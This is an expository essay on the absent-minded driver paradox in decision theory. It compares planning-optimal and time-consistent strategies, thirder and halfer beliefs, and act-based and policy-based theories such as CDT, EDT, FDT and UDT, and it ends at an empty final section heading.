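# The absent-minded driver as a test of act-based and policy-based decision theories

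## The driver's problem and the plan made before the trip

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. It concerns a person who may face the same choice twice on one journey and cannot tell, either time, whether it is the first or the second. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They used it to argue that the best plan a person can make before a trip may look like a mistake to him while he is carrying it out, even though his wishes have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. The journal printed several replies in the same volume, and philosophers and contributors to decision-theory forums have debated the case since. Much of the disagreement is about whether a rational person should evaluate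 the single act in front of him or the rule by which he acts every time.

### The story

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there he must leave the motorway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, with a payoff of 1. The payoffs measure how much he values each outcome, on a scale that lets him compare gambles by their expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

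The two intersections look alike to him, and he cannot remember at either one whether he has already driven through the other. He knows this about himself while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out external memory aids, since a note on the dashboard would make the problem trivial. The driver need not literally forget, though. A driver looking for the 17th exit might picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the 17th. The decision-maker could also be an organisation whose agents act at different moments on the same instruction, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to the mathematician John Isbell.

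Game theorists represent such a situation as a decision tree. Each point where someone must act is a node, each available action is a branch from that node, and each complete path through the tree ends in a payoff. Nodes that the decision-maker cannot tell apart form an information set. He knows which information set he has reached but not which node in it, so any rule he adopts must treat all the nodes in a set alike. Under the current definitions, which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a problem has imperfect recall if the player can forget something he knew or did earlier, and it has absentmindedness if one path through the tree reaches the same information set more than once.

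The second condition is much stronger. Someone who has forgotten whether he turned left or right an hour ago has imperfect recall, but he made only one of those turns, and he faces his present choice only once. The driver's two intersections are on the same road, so if he continues at the first, he will reach the second that same night.

### The best plan

Suppose first that the driver can only choose a definite action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. He has just two such plans, because both intersections belong to one information set. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends at the motel and gets 1. No pure strategy takes him home, so his best plan is to continue.

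The driver can do better by tossing a coin at each intersection, because he may then continue at the first and exit at the second, which no pure strategy allows. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between the two pure strategies would be worse than planning to continue, since it would give him 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A rule that fixes probabilities for the actions at an information set and randomises anew on every visit is called a behavioural strategy.

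Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He exits at the first with probability 1 − p. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability p².

| Outcome | Payoff | Probability | With a fair coin (p = 1/2) | With p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0 | 1 − p | 1/2 | 1/3 |
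| Second exit, home | 4 | p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Past both, motel | 1 | p² | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff | | 4p − 3p² | 1.25 | 4/3 |

The expected payoff of the trip, seen from the bar, is therefore

U(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has slope 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. This plan is called planning-optimal or ex ante optimal. It gives the driver a slightly lower chance of getting home than a fair coin would (2/9 against the maximum of 1/4), but it is better overall because it also lowers his risk of taking the first exit.

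Randomising does not usually help a decision-maker who wants the highest expected payoff. Isbell showed in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, for every behavioural strategy there is a pure strategy that does at least as well. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof uses the form of the expected payoff. If no path visits an information set twice, the probabilities of the actions there enter the formula only to the first power, so the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the different actions, plus a part that the choice does not affect. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the decision-maker can put all the weight on the best action at each information set in turn and lose nothing.

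This argument does not apply to the driver because the expected payoff includes a term in p², so its maximum may lie between 0 and 1. Whether it does depends on the payoffs, so absentmindedness is necessary for randomising to beat every pure strategy but does not guarantee it. If getting home were worth only 1.5, the expected payoff would be 1.5p − 0.5p², which rises until p = 1, and the driver should always continue. But for any tree with absentmindedness, randomising beats every pure strategy under some set of payoffs. One such set assigns 1 to an outcome that requires different actions on two visits to the same information set, and 0 to every other outcome.

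Longer roads follow the same pattern. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with three indistinguishable nodes, in which continuing twice and then exiting yields 10, continuing three times yields 1, and everything else yields 0. If the driver continues with probability p at each node, the expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³. Always continuing yields 1, as before, while continuing with probability 20/27 yields about 1.83.

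### Second thoughts at the intersection

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) distinguish the planning stage, when the driver is still in the bar, from the action stage, when he is at an intersection. Everything so far belongs to the planning stage. The paradox appears when he reconsiders his plan at the action stage, and it is simplest if he has no coin to flip.

The driver has planned to continue, which is worth 1, and now arrives at an intersection. Since his plan takes him through both intersections, he considers it equally likely that he is at the first or the second. The two main rules for forming such beliefs agree on one half here, though they disagree about most other plans. If he exits now, he has an even chance of getting 0 or 4, so exiting seems to be worth 2. Continuing leads to the motel from either intersection and is still worth 1, so he would like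 to abandon his plan.

In the cases economists usually study, people abandon a plan because their tastes change, as when a dieter sees the dessert trolley, or because they learn how some chance event turned out. Neither has happened to the driver. He knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and the only change since then is that he has reached one.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a conflict between two principles. The first is that someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again when he acts, unless his information or preferences have changed. On this principle the driver continues. The second is that one should always maximise expected payoff given one's current beliefs, and on this principle he exits. In ordinary problems, where the agent has perfect recall, the two never conflict, because a plan that is optimal at the outset remains optimal at every point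 it leads to. The conflict is uncomfortable because both principles seem to be part of choosing rationally.

An obvious objection to the second line of thought is that the figure of 2 depends on a belief of one half, which in turn depends on the driver being someone who continues. If he is someone who exits on reaching this conclusion, he will exit at the first intersection and get 0. Piccione and Rubinstein raise this point. Once the driver infers that he would have exited earlier, he must conclude that he is at the first intersection, so he should continue, which restores the belief he began with. The objection shows that the reasoning never settles, but not which step is wrong, since one half is the right belief for a driver who always continues.

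Letting the driver randomise does not remove the difficulty, at least as Piccione and Rubinstein first set it up. If he reconsiders the whole plan at an intersection, he no longer chooses to continue with probability 2/3. On their calculation, the only plan that survives such a review is to continue with probability 4/9, while Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, arrive at about 0.53. Aumann and colleagues replied that the considerations before the trip and at an intersection do differ, but that no inconsistency follows. They also suggested that the case without a coin was of little interest. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) disagreed in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their answer to the critics, and held that the paradox keeps its full force in that case. They argued that rational choice means choosing well from a given set of alternatives, and that nothing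 guarantees the set includes a randomising device. This seems right as far as it goes, since a theory of rational choice that applied only to people who can randomise would be odd.

They called commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior" but said they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They mentioned the possibility of giving up maximising expected payoff in cases like this. In the standard theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the states of the world do not depend on what the decision-maker does. But the driver himself brings about the state of "being at the second intersection" by continuing at the first.

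### Five theories of choice

The dispute over the driver overlaps with a wider one about how to evaluate options. The standard example in that wider dispute is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that he would take both.

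Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. The agent imagines changing the act and its effects while holding the rest of the world fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is already full or empty, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the agent would expect on learning that they had done it. People who take only the closed box nearly always find it full, so an agent who follows EDT takes only that box.

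Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, developed timeless decision theory (TDT). An agent who follows TDT chooses as if he were setting the output of the computation he implements. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees his choice by running the same computation, her prediction varies with his choice in the scenarios he compares, so he takes one box.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that function. They concede that nobody yet has a general method for finding out what depends on it.

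Wei Dai, a computer engineer, introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent who follows UDT compares his options using the probabilities he started with, without updating them on what he observes. Version 1.0 selects the output for each possible input separately, and version 1.1 selects the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes the version 1.1 procedure, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping before using any input, keeps the best one, and looks up the output when he receives an input.

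An act-based theory evaluates each act now available in light of present information. CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, are act-based. A policy-based theory evaluates policies, which are complete mappings from observations to actions. UDT 1.1 is the clearest case. FDT is harder to place. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula that compares single acts, but they explain in a footnote that they would rather compare policies and that the difference does not matter for the problems they discuss.

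The driver's problem is an unusual test of these theories because nobody predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice matters twice because somebody else has modelled it. According to LessWrong's account, the driver's two choices are linked only by his own poor memory, so any trouble he meets is of his own making. Critics of one-boxing often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, but that objection doesn't apply here, because the payoffs depend only on where the driver leaves the road.

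The link between his choices at the two intersections is only partly causal. Continuing at the first intersection causes him to reach the second, and CDT recognises this kind of causation. His choice at the second has no effect on his choice at the first, but the same person makes both, reasoning in the same way from the same evidence. He has only one observation, "I am at an intersection", so his whole policy is the single number p. His act and his policy differ only in that the act is what he does on this visit and the policy is what he does on every visit.

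The driver also needs a belief about where he is if his decision theory uses one. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combined causal and evidential decision theory with each of the two main rules for forming that belief, and found that each of the four combinations leads to a different solution.

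## The probability of being at the first intersection

α is the probability that the driver, on reaching an intersection, assigns to its being the first. He has to work it out from his own rule. A driver who always exits never reaches the second intersection, so his α is 1. For a driver who always continues, α is one half, as in the case without a coin. For a driver who randomizes between exiting and continuing, the two standard ways of calculating α give different values.

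### Counting visits and counting trips

Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief consistent with a strategy if it matches a long-run frequency. Imagine that the driver makes the same trip again and again and follows the same rule each time. The probability of being at a particular intersection should then equal that intersection's share of all his visits. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 and makes 900 trips. He arrives at the first intersection 900 times and at the second about 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first, and α is 3/5. In general he reaches the first intersection once per trip and the second p times per trip on average, which gives

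α = 1/(1 + p).

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability given evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the resemblance is only in the notation. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the evidence, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the denominator here is the expected number of visits, which exceeds 1 because one trip can include two visits.

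They also define a rival rule, which they call Z-consistency. The driver starts from the probability of each complete course the trip might take and divides it equally among the intersections he visits on that course. With probability 1 − p he leaves at the first exit, and all of that probability goes to the first intersection. With probability p he passes through both, so each gets p/2. Adding up the shares of the first intersection gives

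α = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

With p = 2/3 this comes to 2/3 instead of 3/5.

| Probability of continuing, p | α by share of visits, 1/(1 + p) | α by dividing each trip, 1 − p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 (about 0.69) | 7/9 (about 0.78) |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two values are equal when the driver is certain to exit or certain to continue, and they never differ by more than about 0.09. But the rules also imply different probabilities for how the driver's coin will land, and that difference affects what he should do. Piccione and Rubinstein use the frequency rule in their analysis. They consider the other rule reasonable too, although they note that a series of bets could exploit someone who follows it. They say they have no firm view about which is right.

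### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually call the two rules the thirder rule and the halfer rule, after rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put a woman to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

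Adam Elga argued that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, and David Lewis argued for one half. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the reasoning on each side. Halfers hold that she knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no information about the coin and she should keep the probability she gave heads before. Thirders begin with the three awakenings that might be hers: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. She cannot tell them apart, and each had a one-half chance of happening, so she should consider them equally likely.

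A driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection is in nearly the same position as Beauty. Exiting at the first intersection corresponds to heads, since it leaves him with one visit instead of two, and α corresponds to the probability that today is Monday, which is 2/3 for a thirder and 3/4 for a halfer. Schwarz (2008) draws this parallel in *The Absentminded Driver*. He notes that the driver tosses his coin after reaching the first intersection, while Beauty's coin is usually tossed before she wakes, but he agrees with the common view that the timing makes no difference. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains a problem with Beauty's structure, in which chance selects a path with either one or two visits to an information set. Their frequency rule gives each of the three possible positions a probability of 1/3, and their alternative gives 1/2 to the position on the one-visit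 path and 1/4 to each of the other two.

The driver decides how likely he is to reach the second intersection, whereas the chance that Beauty wakes twice is one half whatever she thinks or does.

### A belief that depends on the choice

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can first estimate the chance of rain and then choose, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The driver can't work in that order, because he wants to know α to choose p but needs p to calculate α.

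Decision theorists say the case departs from Savage's theory because its acts and states are not independent. The driver's present choice cannot affect which intersection he is at, because he is already there. But the rule he has been following helped bring him there, and his present choice is evidence about that rule.

When the driver compares several values of p at an intersection, he has to decide whether to recalculate α for each one or keep it at the value that fits the rule he has followed so far. Schwarz thinks Piccione and Rubinstein are mistaken to keep α fixed while p varies. But they are asking whether a driver who has followed a given plan up to now would want to depart from it, and where he is likely to be depends on the plan he has followed, not on the plans he is considering.

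### Doing without the probability

Some writers conclude that α causes so much trouble because there is no such probability, or at least none that the driver needs.

One argument from the forum debate starts from the definition of an event in probability theory as something that either happens or doesn't each time an experiment is run. Here the experiment is the trip. "The driver gets home" is an event, since it is true of some trips and false of the rest. "I am at the first intersection and not at the second" is not an event, because on a trip that takes him past the first exit he is at both intersections in turn, so the statement has no single truth value for that trip. The only event he can learn of on arriving is that he is at one intersection or the other. That is true on every trip, so it has probability 1, and learning it changes none of his beliefs. He therefore has no reason to change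 his plan.

dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, reaches the same conclusion by considering the word "here". In his view, "here" picks out a place only from the perspective of the person using it. Nobody drew the driver's present location from a pool of locations, so there is no distribution for a probability to describe. The only legitimate payoff function is the one he used in the bar.

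The argument about events depends on taking whole trips as the unit. Piccione and Rubinstein show that one can also derive the frequency rule from a set of possibilities that includes the time, and in such a set "this is the first intersection" is an ordinary event. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, similarly use pairs of a complete path and a point on that path. Still, the story gives probabilities only for the paths, so the analyst has to add weights for the points along them. Grove and Halpern compare two sets of weights, which correspond to the halfer and thirder rules. They claim that the expected value of a game from the standpoint of an absentminded player in the middle of it is not well defined.

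Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that nothing can settle those weights. She distinguishes superficial from pure self-location. Someone who wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is faces the superficial kind. In one possible world this person slept until seven and in another until nine, and biological processes determine which world is actual, so there is something for the belief to match. Pure self-location is uncertainty about one's position within a single world whose every other detail is settled, as when a man learns that an exact duplicate of him exists and wonders whether he is the original or the duplicate. No physical process puts him in one position or the other, so there is no objective chance for his credence, or degree of belief, to match.

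Adlam argues that practical success cannot settle which credences are right either. Suppose that several indistinguishable people each bet on which of them they are. If everyone's winnings matter equally, they will do best with equal credences. If some people's winnings matter more, they will do best with credences weighted in the same proportions. Either way, the credences only restate how much each person's winnings matter, so there is nothing more to discover once the goal is fixed. Adlam borrows the term "caring measure" for credences of this kind. She holds that the same is true of different moments in one person's life, and that rationality does not dictate these credences because it does not dictate whom or what to care about.

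The driver is uncertain both about how the trip will turn out and about where he is on it. Adlam sets such mixed cases aside, but her view can be applied to them. She allows that there may be a right way to distribute credence over whole possible worlds, and holds that one is then free to divide each world's share among the positions inside it. The driver's coin gives probability 1 − p to the trip that ends at the first exit and p to trips that reach both intersections. If he may divide p between the two intersections as he likes, α can be anything from 1 − p to 1. With p = 2/3, the range is 1/3 to 1, and the halfer's equal division is one of the permitted choices.

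Her practical argument applies less directly to the driver than to duplicates. Duplicates can win separate sums, so it makes sense to ask whose winnings count for more. The driver at the first intersection and the driver at the second share a single payoff for the trip, so there are no separate winnings to weight. This seems to strengthen the case for choosing without α.

Armstrong proposes choosing an action without assigning a probability to being at the first intersection. He treats the absent-minded driver as a variant of Sleeping Beauty, and he thinks the usual grounds for assigning a probability do not determine a single value in these cases. Long-run frequencies favour thirders if one counts Beauty's correct guesses, and halfers if one counts the experiments in which she guesses correctly. Her behaviour does not reveal her credence either, since an evidential decision theorist who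 is a halfer will generally make the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who is a thirder.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory ("anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own existence or position) uses only what both sides accept, including the chances of the coin, the agent's preferences, the fact that the agents are identical, and ordinary decision theory for cases in which nobody is uncertain of their position. This is enough for the driver, since the calculation in the bar used nothing more, and he should continue with probability 2/3. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. He claims only that those who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory.

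### Replies from those who keep it

Someone can accept Armstrong's recommendation and still hold that α is a valid probability. In the comments on dadadarren's post, a reader called Measure reported the results of running the trip many times with p = 4/9. The first intersection accounted for 9/13 of all decisions, as the thirder rule predicts. The average payoff was 96/81, or about 1.19, for decisions at the first intersection and 24/9, or about 2.67, for decisions at the second. Weighting these averages by their shares of the decisions gives about 1.64, but the average payoff per trip is only 1.19. The weighted figure is too high because it counts the payoff twice for trips with two decisions. dadadarren replied that if the shares really were probabilities, the weighted figure would be the expected payoff of the present decision and the driver ought to maximise it, but doing so would give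 him the wrong rule.

Another reader, JBlack, answered that the weighted figure is correct for a different problem. Imagine a road with 1,000 intersections. Turning off at the first pays $100, turning off at the second pays nothing, turning off at any later one pays $101, and driving past them all pays nothing. An absent-minded driver who always turns gets $100. If he turns with probability 2% each time, his average trip pays about $99.00, so he should always turn. Now suppose the organisers recruit many drivers with identical habits, use a lottery to assign each of them one decision at an intersection that the car reaches, and pay all of them according to where the car ends up. If they all turn with probability 2%, a driver in this lottery will probably find himself well past the second intersection and can expect about $100.92. His probability of being at the first intersection is now an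 ordinary chance, and it has the thirder value. On this account there is nothing wrong with α, and the absent-minded driver's mistake is using it to maximise an average over decisions when he is paid by the trip.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, recommends rewriting the driver's problem so that no path visits an information set twice. His version has two players, each equally likely to act first. A player acts first with probability 1/2 and second with probability p/2, since he acts second only if the other goes first and continues. When a player's turn comes, the probability that he is first is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + p/2) = 1/(1 + p), an ordinary conditional probability. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone would see the trip in this way. They also noted that the two players can coordinate so that one always exits and the other always continues,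 which gives an expected payoff of 2 that the driver cannot achieve.

Defenders of α also question the assumption that beliefs should change only in response to new information. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) consider a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, so he makes no decisions. They maintain that under absentmindedness, probabilities can change without new information. The passenger initially assigns probability 1/2 to the car leaving at the first exit. On the thirder rule, this falls to 1/3 when he is at an intersection, because he has a 2/3 probability of being at the first, where the car has a 1/2 chance of exiting. A halfer would keep the probability at 1/2 throughout, but only by changing another of his beliefs.

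### A halfer calculation that goes wrong

A calculation from the forum debate shows how easy it is to miss this. The driver is a halfer, so he gives probability 1 − p/2 to being at the first intersection, from which the trip seems to be worth U(p) = 4p − 3p². He gives p/2 to being at the second, where he gets 4 if he exits and 1 if he continues, which is worth 4 − 3p on average. Putting these together gives

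(1 − p/2)(4p − 3p²) + (p/2)(4 − 3p) = 6p − (13/2)p² + (3/2)p³,

which is highest at p = (13 − √61)/9, or about 0.577. It looks as if the halfer too should abandon his plan at the intersection.

The mistake is to use U(p) as the value of being at the first intersection. That figure assumes that, if the driver is there, his coin will tell him to continue with probability p, and a halfer cannot believe this. He assigns 1 − p to the course on which he exits at the first intersection, and all of it belongs to that intersection. He assigns p to the courses on which he continues, and only half of that belongs to the first. Being there is therefore evidence that he is about to exit. The probability that he will continue, given that he is at the first intersection, is

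(p/2)/(1 − p/2) = p/(2 − p),

as Schwarz shows. If p = 2/3, this is 1/2.

The mistake shows up when we add up the driver's probability of getting past the first intersection, which a halfer is supposed to keep at 2/3. With p = 2/3, he has a probability of 2/3 of being at the first intersection and 1/3 of being at the second, in which case he has already passed the first. On the forum's assumption that he continues from the first with probability 2/3, the total is (2/3)(2/3) + 1/3 = 7/9. With the corrected figure of 1/2, it is (2/3)(1/2) + 1/3 = 2/3.

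With the correction, being at the first intersection is worth (p/(2 − p))(4 − 3p). Multiplying this by the halfer's α gives (p/2)(4 − 3p), which is also what the second intersection contributes. The total is 4p − 3p², the same as the expected payoff in the bar, and is highest at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein report a general version of this result by Grove and Halpern, that with halfer weights any given strategy has the same expected payoff at an information set as at the outset. Schwarz concluded that the paradox arises only for thirders, though his calculation requires the driver to assume that he would use whatever p he considers now at the other intersection too.

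In return, the halfer has to accept a strange belief. If he learned that he was at the first intersection, he would have to think that a coin he had not yet tossed, with a known 2/3 chance of sending him onwards, was only 50% likely to do so. Double halfers reject this. In Sleeping Beauty's case, they say that the probability of heads is one half when she wakes and remains one half if she learns that it is Monday, and Adlam thinks that her own argument supports them. A double halfer driver would accept both figures in the forum's calculation, 1 − p/2 for being at the first intersection and p for continuing from there. But he could not then average over the two intersections to get an expected payoff, because by the ordinary rules of probability those figures imply a 7/9 chance that he gets past the first intersection, and he believes that the chance is 2/3. dadadarren, who defends the double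 halfers' answer, argues that they can keep it only if they stop assigning probabilities to "today is Monday" or "this is the first intersection".

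## Revising the whole plan at an intersection

In the bar, the driver chose a single probability, p, for his coin toss at every intersection. In the calculation that produces the paradox, he chooses p again on the road, assuming that the new value will apply to the toss he is about to make and to any later toss on the same trip.

What lies ahead is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first intersection and 4 − 3p if he is at the second, and he weights the two figures by his belief about where he is:

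V(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

This is the formula in Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper. From here on, α is the thirder's credence, because a halfer who reasons consistently gets back to the planning-stage expected payoff, 4p − 3p², and has no reason to change his plan.

The driver values the trip more at an intersection than he did in the bar, even if he keeps the same plan. With p = 2/3 and α = 3/5, V is (3/5)(4/3) + (2/5)(2) = 8/5, whereas in the bar the plan was worth 4/3. Grove and Halpern observed that in the bar he would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, yet he would refuse that price on reaching an intersection he always knew he would reach. The increase matters because some plans gain proportionally more than others, which can change their ranking.

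### Keeping the belief fixed

Suppose first that α stays at the value that fits the plan he has followed so far. Multiplying out the formula gives

V(p) = 4 − 4α + (7α − 3)p − 3αp²,

which has slope (7α − 3) − 6αp. The best p is therefore (7α − 3)/(6α). If α is 1, this is 2/3, the planning-optimal figure, and any smaller α gives a smaller p, because at the second intersection the driver would do best to exit. The original plan survives only if he is certain that he has not yet passed the first exit, a belief that Piccione and Rubinstein call unreasonable. With α = 3/5, the best p is (21/5 − 3)/(18/5) = 1/3. It seems to be worth 9/5, against 8/5 for keeping to the plan.

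If he continues with probability 1/3 at both intersections, however, his expected payoff is U(1/3) = 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he never exited.

Nor would he be content with 1/3 for long. A driver who has been following that plan has α = 3/4, and the formula then recommends 1/2. A driver who has been following 1/2 has α = 2/3, and the recommendation becomes 5/12. In general, if his plan so far has been to continue with probability r, then α = 1/(1 + r) and the best revision is

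p = 2/3 − r/2.

Each revision lands on the other side of 4/9, half as far away as before. At 4/9, α is 9/13 and the formula gives 4/9 again. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan that this revision leaves unchanged time consistent, and 4/9 is the only such plan. Its expected payoff from the start is U(4/9) = 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19.

The conflict also arises when the best plan involves no randomising. Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples amounts to a longer road, with two indistinguishable intersections before a third choice that the driver recognises. Continuing twice and then turning left pays 1, continuing once, exiting and then turning right pays 3, and everything else pays 0. The best plan is to continue both times and turn left, and no randomised plan does as well. But on the road, the driver thinks he is equally likely to be at either of the first two intersections,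 so exiting and then turning right seems to be worth 1.5. Acting on this reasoning would make him exit at the first intersection and get nothing.

### Whether the revision is a surprise

Changing from 2/3 to 1/3 would be right if the driver followed the 2/3 plan night after night and, on one visit in several thousand, chosen at random, a stranger offered to replace the coin in his car for the rest of that trip. Three-fifths of his visits would be to the first intersection, so α would be 3/5. By asking for a coin that continues with probability 1/3, he would average 9/5 instead of 8/5 on the nights when the offer came. An offer at the second intersection would let him use a coin that favours continuing at the first and one that favours exiting at the second, which his absentmindedness normally prevents.

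Unlike the stranger's offer, the driver's own reasoning is available to him at every intersection. If it persuades him now, and he is at the second intersection, then it also persuaded him at the first, where he continued with probability 1/3 rather than 2/3. The figure α = 3/5 applies to a driver whom the argument has never persuaded before. The real fault in the move to 1/3 seems to me to be that the driver calculates α as if he keeps his plan, then uses it to justify abandoning the plan.

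A defender can reply that the calculation only tests whether a plan is stable and is not advice to follow at every intersection. In their answer to the critics, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a version of this test in which the driver controls both tosses. At each intersection he runs a program that calculates the rational strategy. He can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to erase the program and install another, which will continue with some fixed probability p* at this intersection and any later one. They suggest that if the program is rational, he should want to type Y whatever p* is.

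A program that recommends 2/3 fails the test, because a driver who assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection calculates that he should type N for every p* between 0 and 2/3. Only a program that recommends 4/9 passes for all values of p*. But a driver who always types N sees the prompt only once per trip, at the first intersection, because the program is gone afterwards. If he knows this about himself, he can infer from the prompt that he is at the first intersection, so α is 1 and the best p is 2/3.

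The 4/9 program has the opposite problem. If the driver is offered p* = 2/3, he types Y to keep his current program, because with α = 9/13 switching appears to lower his expected payoff from about 1.64 to about 1.54. But if he always typed N to this offer, he would average 4/3 per trip instead of 32/27. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that it is easy to find a test that the 4/9 program fails.

Joseph Halpern, writing in the same volume, assumed that a driver who reviews his plan believes he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest he may have reasoned that someone who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity. They object that a driver who is content with his plan also learns something from that, and has no grounds for ruling out the second intersection. The objection seems fair, but the inference still holds for a driver who does want to change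 his plan, and the formula's answer of 1/3 applies to that driver.

### Whether the choice carries over

The formula also assumes that the p chosen now will govern a later toss. Aumann and colleagues reject this, arguing that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that the alternative is no less strange, since it requires the driver to believe that a change of mind now is a one-time event with no bearing on what he will do when identical circumstances recur. They find some appeal in both assumptions but think neither is valid everywhere. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, likewise denies that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees his situation.

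But a driver who expects to reason the same way at the second intersection should also suppose that he reasoned the same way at the first. A change of mind now is then as much evidence about the previous toss as about the next one, so he has to recalculate α for each p he considers.

### Letting the belief move with the plan

Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula gives

V(p) = (4p − 3p²)/(1 + p) + p(4 − 3p)/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

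Its slope has the same sign as 8 − 12p − 6p², which is zero at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The formula gives that plan a value of about 1.67 and the plan made in the bar a value of 1.6. According to Schwarz, Rabinowicz worked through this combination in an appendix to *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). The paper accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, but argues that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent.

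The recommended p is higher than 4/9 because the driver's expected payoff is higher at the second intersection, where it is 4 − 3p, than at the first, where it is p(4 − 3p). A larger p makes it more likely that he has already reached the second intersection. The new formula includes this effect, which favours a larger p, while the calculation with α fixed left it out.

An evidential decision theorist can defend this, because choosing p is evidence of having followed p so far. Schwarz agrees that a thirder who follows EDT should use this formula. Milano and Perea defend 0.53 with an argument from betting, and one reading of timeless decision theory leads to the same number. The calculation also avoids the mismatch in the move to 1/3, since the belief always fits the plan under consideration, but the quantity it maximises is a weakness.

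### Is it double counting?

The two terms in the formula are equal, and each is U(p)/(1 + p), so

V(p) = 2U(p)/(1 + p).

V(p) is the average final payoff over many trips, counting each trip once for every intersection the driver reaches on it.

The answer changes because the driver divides the notebook's total by the number of entries, which averages 1 + p per trip and so depends on his choice. The forum debate usually blames double counting, since a trip that ends at home or at the motel puts two entries in the notebook. But every trip with a payoff above zero passes both intersections, so the notebook's total is exactly twice the total payoff for any p, and 2U(p) is highest at 2/3, just as U(p) is.

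Over 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver takes the first exit 300 times, gets home 200 times and ends up at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200. With a fair coin, the numbers are 450, 225 and 225, and the total is 1,125. His notebook lists the trip's payoff once for each intersection he reaches. With p = 2/3, it has 1,500 entries adding up to 2,400, an average of 1.6. With the fair coin, it has 1,350 entries adding up to 2,250, an average of 1.67. The fair coin looks better by this average, although it earns him less, because it leads to 150 more trips that end at the first exit. Each of those trips adds a single 0 to the notebook, while a trip that continues adds two entries.

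This separation of the doubling from the division works only because the first exit has a payoff of 0. Subtracting 1 from all three payoffs doesn't change the driver's preferences, but a trip that ends at the first exit then contributes one entry of −1. Counting the longer trips twice, without dividing, would now make 7/12 look best instead of 2/3. Dividing by 1 + p still gives 0.53, because the average of the entries falls by 1 whatever p is. The double-counting diagnosis is right that long trips appear too often for someone who is paid by the trip, but it leaves out that the driver's choice of p changes the number of entries.

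### What the plans earn

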